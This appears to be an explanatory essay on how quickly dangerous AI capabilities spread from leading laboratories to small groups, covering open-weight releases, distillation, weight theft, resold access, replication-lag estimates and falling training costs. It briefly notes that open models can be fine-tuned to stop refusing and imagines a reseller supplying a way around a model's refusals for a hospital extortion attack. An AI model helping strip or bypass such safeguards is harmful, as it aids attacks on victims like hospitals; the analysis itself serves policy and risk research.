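# How quickly dangerous AI capabilities spread from leading laboratories to small groups

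## How AI capabilities reach people who did not build them

Artificial intelligence (AI) capabilities diffuse when something that only one laboratory's best model can do becomes available to other people. Most of what spreads is useful or harmless, such as cheaper programming help or better translation. Researchers and governments worry about a narrower set of abilities, mainly in hacking and in biological and chemical weapons, and about how soon people with little money and no ties to a laboratory or a state can use them.

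A frontier model is one whose capabilities are at or near the highest publicly known at a given date. Every frontier model eventually loses that status as better ones appear, but it keeps its abilities. A model that could help someone break into a hospital's computers when it was released can still do so two years later, when far more people may be able to run it or a similar model.

### Training a model and running it

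Modern AI models are neural networks, which are made of layers of simple, connected calculating units. The strength of each connection is set by a number called a weight. Training adjusts the weights a little after each mistake, over billions or trillions of examples of text, images or code. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages of training. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad knowledge. Post-training refines the model with further examples and feedback, and developers also use this stage to teach it to refuse harmful requests.

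Training a model produces a very large file of weights. Running the model on a question, which engineers call inference, does not require repeating the training. The network processes the question using the fixed weights and produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The two activities differ enormously in cost. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and the top AI companies now spend far more than that in total. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, reports in *The finances of AI* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Those figures cover the whole company, not a single model. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing a frontier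 model, research staff 29–49%, and energy the small remainder.

AI developers spend much of their computing budget on finding out what works. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models it never released. A follower could in theory skip many of those experiments and reach the same result at a fraction of the cost. If followers do this, final runs should take up a larger share of their R&D computing budgets. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI, 22.6% at the Chinese developer MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, also Chinese. MiniMax's share fits this prediction, but Z.ai's does not clearly do so. The estimates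 cover only three companies and have wide error bars, so they cannot establish whether followers skip these experiments.

Someone who only uses a model does not have to pay to develop it. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, cited a reported $78 million for the computing that trained GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens of inference. At that rate, $1,000 bought at least 200 million tokens, or roughly 150 million words. An agent working for days uses far more tokens than a person chatting, and anyone running a large model needs to own or rent suitable chips. Even so, using a model costs several orders of magnitude less than training it, which is why a capability can spread beyond those who could afford to create it.

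### Closed models, open-weight models and agents

A closed model is one that outsiders can use only through its developer's service or an authorised host. The developer keeps the weights on its own or its host's machines, and customers send requests to the model through a chat page or a programming interface for software. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model (train it a little further on their own examples) without giving them the weights. Because every request passes through its systems, the company running the model can filter questions and answers, watch for suspicious patterns and ban accounts. These measures, together with the model's training to refuse harmful requests, are its safeguards.

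An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that many developers withhold the training data and much of the code. Someone would need those parts to rebuild the model from scratch, but not to run or alter it, so the weights are what matter for misuse.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it no longer sees what users ask, and a user with some skill can train the model to stop refusing requests. The developer also cannot take the model back. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a file, and Bengio and colleagues consider deletion a real barrier to casual wrongdoers. But a determined person can still find a copy someone else has kept.

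A model by itself turns an input into an output. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The software around the model, called the scaffold, supplies the tools, a memory and a working procedure. If a user asks for a flaw in a program, a plain chat model can describe what to look for, while an agent can open the code, run a test, read the error message and try something else.

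Scaffolds are ordinary software and spread separately from models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) lists several ways people had drawn more out of models after their release: asking them to reason step by step, connecting them to a calculator or a search engine, and fine-tuning them for one task. A test on the day of release therefore gives a lower bound on what other people will eventually get a published model to do.

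### Which capabilities, and which people

A dangerous capability is one that could substantially help cause large-scale harm. Anderljung and colleagues offered four examples: letting a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive disinformation tailored to each reader, hacking on an unprecedented scale, and evading human control. Weapons and hacking matter most when capabilities spread to small groups, because they could let a few people do damage far out of proportion to their number.

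The authors admitted that they could not say where "sufficiently dangerous" begins. A partial answer is to consider how much risk a model adds beyond that of existing tools, which Bengio and colleagues discuss as "marginal risk". They rightly warn that each release may add only a little risk compared with the previous one, but these small increases can add up to a large one.

Helping with one step of an attack does not by itself cause harm. Anderljung and colleagues cite researchers who set a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find. It produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that the researchers predicted would be at least as deadly. Someone would still have had to synthesise and release one of them. In hacking, the same skill also helps defenders, who can repair a flaw if they find it first. Anderljung and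 colleagues judged in 2023 that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities this severe, but the spread of hacking capability in 2026 has made that judgement out of date.

Here, a small unaffiliated group means a few people with no state backing or privileged access to a laboratory, and with between a few hundred and a few million dollars to spend. Their skill can range from a hobbyist's to an experienced professional's. The term excludes employees who can reach a laboratory's model weights from the inside, even if they are poor or isolated.

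Figures from RAND help to compare such a group with better-equipped ones. RAND sorted hacking operations into five classes by people, time, money and access, and *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale. The scale describes attempts to break into AI developers, so it is only a rough guide to who could misuse a model. The table takes its criminal and state rows from that scale and its laboratory row from Denain and Wu.

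| Actor | People and time | Money | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small unaffiliated group | One person for some days, up to a few people for months | Hundreds of dollars to a few million in all | Public tools and whatever access it can buy |
| Large criminal organisation | About ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million for one operation | Major attack infrastructure already in place |
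| State agency | From 100 specialists for a year to 1,000 for several years | $10 million for a standard operation, up to $1 billion for a top priority | Legal cover, interception of communications |
| Rival laboratory | A permanent research staff | $141 million (MiniMax) and $216 million (Z.ai) for a year of research computing | Experience of training large models |

The first two rows differ in more than money. A rich small group can outspend a criminal operation but still lack its experienced staff and network of hijacked computers. The gap between a small group and a laboratory is far larger. A group with $1 million has less than 1% of what MiniMax, a small company compared with OpenAI, spent on research computing in a year. Such a group cannot train a frontier model and, unlike a state, cannot order or pay someone else to train one, so it has to wait until a capability becomes available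 to it.

### The routes out of the laboratory

A capability can leave the laboratory where it first appeared in five ways:

- Another developer trains its own model to the same level.
- A developer publishes the weights of a model that has the capability.
- Someone trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique known as distillation, which requires access to the stronger model's outputs but not to its weights.
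- Someone steals the weights, or the knowledge of how to produce them.
- Someone with an account on a closed model resells the use of it to people whom the developer would turn away.

Each route gives the recipient something different. Downloaded or stolen weights are nearly ready to use. RAND named only two further requirements for abusing a stolen model: the computing power to run it and its architecture (the layout of the network), which a thief might work out from the weights. A stolen training technique is much less useful to a small group. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that it has value only for an actor with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, although a thief without them could sell it to someone better equipped. A buyer of resold access can use the original model at full strength, but the developer can still notice and close the account.

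These routes can also combine. A rival laboratory may distil a closed model into its own model and then publish the weights, making the closed model's capability available to everyone.

### The "proliferation problem" of 2023

Anderljung and colleagues described this problem early, in a white paper with 24 authors from universities, policy institutes and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued for regulating frontier models for three reasons. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a deployed model. The third reason, which they called the "Proliferation Problem", is that frontier models can spread rapidly, which makes it hard to hold anyone accountable for them.

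The paper's argument rested on cost: the most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars to create but very little to use, so many more people could afford to misuse one than to build one. The paper described three ways for a model to spread: open release, reproduction by another developer, and theft, which could happen even before the model was deployed. Closed models spread more slowly, but other developers commonly matched or improved on newly announced results within one to two years, because many leading models relied on simple methods and freely available data. The difficulties of detecting dangerous abilities and containing models also made each other worse, because a developer that fails to notice a dangerous ability may learn only after the weights are public that it should have guarded the model.

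The passage holds up well as history, though its numbers are out of date. Building a frontier model has become many times more expensive since 2023, so fewer groups can do it, but the higher cost doesn't reduce the number of people who can use a model once it is built. The last step of the argument is weaker, because it shows only that many people will be able to afford to use a dangerous model, not that they will succeed in what they try to do with it.

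### Three meanings of "reproducible"

Anderljung and colleagues collected examples of how quickly models had spread, with a "time to proliferate" for each. The times range from almost nothing to about two years, partly because they measure different events. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of May 2020, the time is seven months, because DeepMind had apparently developed a better model, Gopher, by that December. Nobody outside DeepMind could download Gopher then, and the company did not announce it for another year. For LLaMA, a language model from Meta, the time is one week. Meta gave the weights to approved researchers, and users posted them on public websites against the terms, so nobody had to rebuild the model. For AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, the time is about two years, which is how long it took an outside group to match it and publish the result.

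People who call a capability "reproducible" may mean any of three things:

- Someone else can build an equal model.
- Anyone can download an equal model.
- A small group can use such a model well enough to cause harm.

An invented example illustrates how much time can pass between a capability's first appearance, its open release and its use for harm. In January a company's closed model becomes the first that can break into a well-defended office network without human help. A competitor finishes an equally capable closed model in June. The following February a third developer publishes the weights of a model that matches both. Three people who hope to extort money from a hospital download it that week, but their attack fails because they have rented too few chips and their agent cannot stay on task for more than an hour. In August they find a better scaffold that a stranger posted online,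 and the attack works. The competitor matched the first model after five months, the open model appeared after 13, and the attack succeeded after 19.

The order can also vary. If a reseller had sold the same three people an account on the original model in March, along with a way around its refusals, they might have succeeded two months after the capability first existed and three months before any competitor matched it.

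A replication lag is the time between the first model to reach a capability level and the first model of a stated, more accessible kind to reach it. The kind must be stated because the lag varies with it. In the invented case, the lag is five months to a second closed model and 13 months to an open-weight one. Both lags can be measured from public releases, provided that developers announce what they have built. The 19 months to a successful attack are much harder to observe, because extortionists seldom disclose when their tools began to work and victims may never learn which model was involved.

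## How the lag behind the frontier is measured

Most published estimates of the replication lag compare closed models with open-weight ones. For a score s on a given test, the lag is the date on which an open-weight model first reaches s minus the date on which a closed model first did:

L(s) = T_open(s) − T_closed(s)

To use the formula, a researcher has to choose a test, a date for each model, and a rule for deciding when two models are equally capable. Depending on these choices, estimates of the lag for 2026 range from two to ten months.

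### A worked example

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag with scores from the Progress Index, a scale on which the testing company Artificial Analysis compares models from different years. For each major open-weight release, the lag is the number of days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag, L(337), is 64 days.

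For 3 December, Raschka gave a figure of 93 days for the same model. Both numbers are right. The 64 days are how long people waited for an open-weight model at that level, so that figure is fixed. The 93 days are how long ago that level had first been reached, as of 3 December, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model. That figure grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and then it drops. The gap is therefore smaller when measured just after a strong open release than just before the next one, even if open developers keep exactly the same pace.

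On 3 December, the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and no open-weight model had yet scored above 337. Researchers can calculate the lag for a given score only after an open-weight model reaches it, so anyone preparing for the spread of Fable 5.2's capabilities has to forecast the lag.

The lag also differs between American and Chinese open-weight models. Amazon published the weights of its model Ergo on 1 December. Ergo scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier, on 9 June. But the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed 323 by 4 November at the latest, so the lag for anyone willing to use it was at most 148 days. The 175-day lag for American open-weight models is useful to a company that avoids Chinese software, but a small group planning an attack has no reason to avoid it.

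### Estimates from three to ten months

Epoch AI measures the gap with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of questions or tasks) into one score. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of mid-2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. It plotted the best closed and best open scores over time and averaged the horizontal distance between the two lines. It counted an open model as level when the difference in scores was not statistically significant. For example, DeepSeek-V2 counted as having caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, with a score of 125 against 126.

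In May 2026 Epoch AI put the average lag at four months, using a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. They tested significance by repeatedly resampling the benchmark results and refitting the index. If the open model came out ahead in at least 5% of the refits, they counted it as level. This rule is generous to open models, and the average rose to six months when the researchers required the open model to score higher than the closed one.

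The estimates of three months and then four don't establish that the gap widened. The earlier one averages over score levels reached during nearly three years, while the later one averages over days in a five-month period and so includes the waiting time between open releases. Four months is also well inside the earlier estimate's confidence interval.

One 2026 comparison measured the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks instead of using a combined index. On most of them, it set thresholds at every five percentage points and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. About 110 of these intervals passed the comparison's checks. In the most recent ones, open models were roughly 4–6 months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and 8–10 months behind on the eight with private questions.

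A further estimate uses the length of tasks that models can complete. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, explains the measure in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and updates it as it tests new models. METR gives agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each agent's results, which shows the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work alone, and agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do.

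Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to these horizons and estimated a lag of about 4.4 months. It also found that horizons were doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, so the lag is not constant. If both trends continued from a 4.4-month gap, open models would overtake closed ones in about 11 months. The open-weight trend is based on few tests, though, so it is weak evidence for that projection. METR does not test every notable model, and when it updated its list in May 2026, the latest open-weight entry was still Kimi K2 Thinking, added the previous November.

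### Why the estimates differ

The largest difference, between public and private benchmarks, probably comes from training. Once a benchmark's questions are public, a developer can train its model on similar ones, or the questions can end up in the training data by accident. The model then scores better than it would on unfamiliar problems of the same difficulty. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that open developers do this more aggressively, and warns that its estimate may therefore understate the gap. For example, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), at the research firm SemiAnalysis, report in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 outscores Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks they chose. They still prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

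Private tests, by contrast, can make the lag look too long, for three reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run open models through an outside host that promises not to store data, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Closed models also appear on more of these tests, which gives them more chances of an early lucky score. Finally, OpenAI has had access to part of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, so some of the private questions are not fully private. Even so, the private figure is probably the better guide to misuse, because attacking a real company's network is unlike answering a published exam question.

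The choice of index can affect the measured lag as much as the secrecy of the questions does. DeepSeek-R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first open-weight model to come close to OpenAI's "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Raschka put it 130 days behind, which dates the matching closed model to 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview. On Cloutier and colleagues' benchmarks, R1 fell short of o1-preview, and no open model matched it until DeepSeek updated R1 in May 2025, 8.5 months after o1-preview's release. In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, R1 is above o1-preview and just below the full o1 of December 2024, which makes the lag 34 days.

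Any index also averages over abilities that spread at different speeds. Mozilla reported that Kimi K3 debuted in first place in a public ranking of models for building website interfaces, ahead of every closed model. On expert-graded professional work, however, it trailed Fable 5 by 92 points on the Elo scale, which is based on head-to-head results. A general lag is therefore a poor substitute for measuring hacking or biology abilities directly. Models small enough to run on a home computer are also further behind than the best open-weight models.

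The measured lag also depends on which dates are used. OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024 but did not release it until 16 April 2025, so measuring from the announcement gives a lag 117 days longer than measuring from the release. Developers of open models may also announce a model and promise to release the weights later. Mozilla's ranking of the top ten models in September 2026 had a separate label for such models. For misuse, the lag should be measured to the date the weights can be downloaded, because until then the developer can still refuse a customer.

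Finally, public release dates don't show when a laboratory first had a capability. Cloutier and colleagues note that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release. Measured from the end of GPT-4's training, DeepSeek-V2's lag grows from 14 months to 21. Every lag measured from a public release therefore understates the time since the capability first existed, and some models are never released. Defenders with early access to an unreleased model have more time than the published lag suggests, but others have only the time after release. Cloutier and colleagues also considered whether longer safety testing had made recent lags look artificially short, but doubted it. They reasoned that even if Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, only 114 days passed before the release of Fable 5, fewer than for GPT-4.

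### Months and capability

The capability gap between open and closed models depends on how far the frontier moved during the lag, as well as on the lag's length in months. Time horizons make it easy to convert a lag into a capability gap. If the closed frontier's horizon doubles every D months and open models are L months behind, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(L/D) times as long as the best open model can.

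METR (2026) found that the frontier's horizon doubled around every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, a four-month lag means that closed models manage tasks about 1.5 times as long as open models do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the same lag now means tasks about 2.2 times as long (2^(4/3.6)). The paper reports that the best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours half the time, so a model four months behind would manage tasks of about 12 and a half hours. To keep the ratio at 1.5, open developers would have had to cut their lag from four months to about two.

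Mozilla gave a ratio of 1.74, which follows from its lag of 4.4 months and its slower doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives 2.3. Mozilla also interpreted the gap too literally, as if a 50% horizon were a cut-off. It stated that either kind of model can do tasks under eight hours and that neither can do tasks over twelve. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, but METR found that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a shorter horizon will still complete some long tasks, and an attacker can often try again.

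The ratio of two horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) reran METR's analysis to include uncertainty in human completion times. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If the 3.6-month doubling time were wrong by 10%, a four-month lag would mean a ratio between 2.0 and 2.4.

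Equal ratios between time horizons need not mean equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises by a fairly even amount with each doubling of task length. Ratios between today's models, whose horizons run to many hours, are therefore easier to compare with each other than with ratios from the years when models struggled with half-hour tasks.

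Results on the ECI are similar. Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The gap produced by a four-month lag has therefore grown from 2 points to almost 5. In early 2026, Epoch AI measured an average gap of 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes nearly seven months to rise that much, which is closer to the stricter six-month estimate than to the headline figure of four months.

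Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has units that always stand for the same amount of improvement, in the way that one degree Celsius always stands for the same difference in temperature. If that is right, an index can rank models but cannot establish that a gap of 8 points is twice as serious as a gap of 4. This problem matters most for comparisons across years, and less for the lag in months, because measuring that lag only requires knowing which of two models is better.

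### The record since 2023

The table shows the lags calculated with the formula from scores and release dates that Epoch AI published in September 2026. Each model in it was the best open-weight model when it came out. A closed model counts as having reached an open-weight model's level only if it scored at least as high, which is stricter than Epoch AI's rule.

| Open-weight model | Released | First closed model at that level | Lag | Points behind the best closed model at release |
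|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 420 days | 3.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 33 days | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 34 days | 3.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 204 days | 4.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 153 days | 7.6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 133 days | 5.2 |

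The individual lags are rough because the closed frontier rises in jumps. If Kimi K2 Thinking had scored one point higher, its lag would have been 149 days instead of 204, and its score is uncertain by more than one point. The overall pattern is less sensitive to such errors. The lag fell from more than a year to about a month, climbed to around half a year during 2025, and has come down somewhat since. In the comparison of 17 benchmarks, the gap was also smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1 and wider afterwards, on both public and private tests.

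The long lag at the start reflects the pace of closed developers' progress as much as that of open developers. The best closed score on the index rose by less than two points in the 14 months after GPT-4's release, so DeepSeek-V2 trailed by 14 months but only 3 points. Kimi K2.6 trailed by only five months, but by more than twice as many points.

Cloutier and colleagues make the strongest case that the lag is steadily narrowing. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the early era, Llama 3.1 405B did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 passed OpenAI's GPT-5.2 after six months. They conclude that the catch-up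 time halves with each era.

Three eras are very few points for a trend, and the result depends on where each one starts. The catch-up time halves when measured from Opus 4.5, but GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same benchmarks, and matching it took six months, about 70% of the previous era's time. Cloutier and colleagues themselves describe a cycle in which a closed laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, then the others work out how it was done and catch up. They measure only from the start of each era, which leaves out most of the gap's rise and fall within it. Raschka's index instead measures back from each open release. On that index, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64.

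The lags since late 2025 support a more modest claim, that the best open-weight models have been catching up faster over the past year, but not that the lag has narrowed steadily since 2023. Even if the catch-up time had halved, the frontier's pace on the ECI more than doubled over the same period, so open models would match a given closed model sooner but still trail the best closed models by just as many ECI points.

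## The falling cost of training an equivalent model

The developers whose open-weight models trail the frontier by a few months all have far larger research budgets than a small group. But the cost of training a model to any fixed level of ability keeps falling, so a small group could in principle wait until it can afford to train an equivalent model itself. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives a simple mathematical account of how this happens and when different developers reach a given level of ability.

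### From money to performance

A developer spends a sum of money, i, on computing. Hardware turns the money into computation, b = f_h(i), where b is the number of arithmetic operations the developer can afford. Algorithms turn the computation into performance, p = f_a(b). Putting the two steps together gives:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word. A capability is something the model can do in the world, such as finding a flaw in a program. Performance rises fairly smoothly with spending, but a capability can appear abruptly once performance passes some level. The equation assumes the developer has enough training data and knows how to run a large training job.

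New chips perform more operations per dollar, and better methods get more performance out of the same number of operations. As a result, the spending needed to reach a given performance falls over time (the access effect), and the performance that a given budget buys rises (the performance effect). For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b of 2025 took about as much training computation as GPT-3 did in 2020, but does far better on a broad test of school and university knowledge.

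Pilz and colleagues illustrated the two effects with three investors with fixed budgets: a large one that pushes the frontier forward, a mid-sized company, and an individual or small collaboration. At the start, none of them can train a model with some "Capability X". The large investor can after one round of progress, the company after two, and the individual after three. By then, the large investor's models are well beyond Capability X.

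The leader stays ahead because everyone in this example uses the same chips and methods, and more money always buys more performance. Progress therefore raises the performance of all three without changing their order. If the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls by a factor of r each year, someone with 1/k of the leader's budget reaches that level log(k)/log(r) years after the leader. This delay stays constant as long as r and k do.

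Real developers depart from these assumptions in several ways. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, which left the leader little room to improve, and others have caught up. A dangerous capability can cause a similar problem even without a ceiling. If an attack requires only a certain level of capability, a small group that reaches that level can carry out the attack however much better the leading models have become, unless defenders use those models to stop it.

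Secret methods lengthen the delay, because the leader then has a better f_a than everyone else. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Some of the fastest recent progress may come from secret methods. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the prediction error of OpenAI's base models has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Several large companies also design their own chips, and probably pay less for computation than outsiders do.

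Growth in the leader's spending also lengthens the wait before a small group can afford to train an equivalent model. GPT-3 cost OpenAI at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023, a nearly threefold rise each year. If the leader's spending keeps rising at that rate, while the small group's budget stays fixed and the cost of training an equivalent model falls tenfold a year, the group would wait over five months longer for each year's frontier model than for the previous year's.

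### How fast the cost has fallen

In 2017, training a program to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, which means the cost fell by a factor of about 3.8 each year. Two years after GPT-3, the company Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price, a fall by a factor of about 3.2 each year. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 56 models, from 29 organisations, that had used more training computation than GPT-3. So within four years of GPT-3's release, dozens of organisations could carry out a training run that had once been at the frontier, though individuals still could not.

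Hardware accounts for the smaller and steadier part of the fall in training costs. The performance per dollar of machine learning chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI puts the improvement since 2023 at 49% a year. Adjusted for inflation, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance, which Epoch AI counts as a 37-fold gain in performance per dollar. At 49% a year, better chips alone would take 17 years to cut the cost of a training run by a factor of 1,000.

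The rest comes from better algorithms and training data, and estimates of their effect differ widely. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for the same performance falls by a factor of 2 to 6 each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) directly compared models of similar ability and found yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but described its method as "quite unreliable". In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

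The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper estimates how quickly the training computation needed to match an existing model falls. For each level of ability, it fits a line through the models that set a new low for the computation needed to reach that level. Across models from 2023 to 2025, the median was a 16-fold fall per year, and a weighted average was almost 60-fold. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen series fall within this range. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, outperformed it with about a tenth of the training computation, equivalent to a 40-fold fall per year.

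MIRI's median is safer to use than its average, which a few models can distort. At one level of ability, the fitted rate was about 30,000 times a year. That fit began with xAI's Grok 3, an inefficient starting point, and about a week later Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less computation. Newer developers may also have trained their models harder for the tests. Reasoning models do part of their work when someone uses them, so some of the computation saved in training is needed later, during use. MIRI settled on about 20 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

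The right measure of how capabilities spread is how quickly followers catch up, which may well be faster than progress at the frontier. A follower knows that the goal is possible, may know roughly how someone reached it, and can train on a stronger model's answers. Only followers with a stronger model to learn from can achieve the fast rates.

### Whether small developers gain as much

The access effect rests on the assumption that better methods help everyone equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training small language models with old and new methods. Most of the newer techniques saved about the same proportion of computation at every model size tested. The exception was the change from LSTMs (the network design common before 2017) to transformers (the design behind today's language models). The transformer needed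 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach a modest accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a higher one.

The researchers then extended these curves to training runs of the size used in 2023. At that size, methods had improved 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1 times a year. Most of the gain came from the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. For very small runs, the total gain was under 100-fold, or at most about 1.5 times a year. Gundlach and colleagues concluded that algorithmic progress has helped the largest developers most.

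The lower figure may not apply directly to a small group, for two reasons. The researchers had to extend their curves across about five orders of magnitude, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Their very small runs were also far smaller than any a small group would attempt. At OpenAI's cost per operation for GPT-3, a run of 10^16 operations would have cost less than a dollar.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested models at a more relevant size, up to 10^19 operations, or a few hundred dollars at GPT-3's price per operation. They took a published training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of the two. Six years of better data cut the computation needed for an equivalent model 12-fold, and six years of better recipes cut it 3.7-fold. The two gains were mostly independent,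 so together they cut it about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The experiment left out the later stages of training, where much of the recent progress has happened, and Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. But it used only public methods and data, which is roughly what a small group would have.

Epoch AI compares two models to explain why the general estimates are so much higher. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. At 10 times a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in between, but the two networks do not look different enough to explain that. Better data probably explains part of the difference, and so do larger training runs, which let developers benefit from methods that help only at large sizes. A group that trains small models on public data benefits little from those methods.

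### From $100 million to $100,000

Suppose a frontier model costs $100 million to train and a small group can spend $100,000. The cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. If it falls by a factor r each year, this takes

log(1000) / log(r) years,

which is about 6.3 years at r = 3 and 3 years at r = 10. Since r includes hardware, the table multiplies each estimate of algorithmic progress by Epoch AI's 1.49 for chips.

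| Estimate | What it measures | Yearly fall in computation | Years from $100 million to $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Public recipes and data, small runs, 2019–2025 | 1.9 times | 6.7 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Training methods at 2023 size, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times | 6.1 |
| Bengio and colleagues | General range | 2 to 6 times | 3.2 to 6.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best guess, all stages of training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 2.6 (1.6 to 6.3) |
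| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 1.5 to 2.2 |

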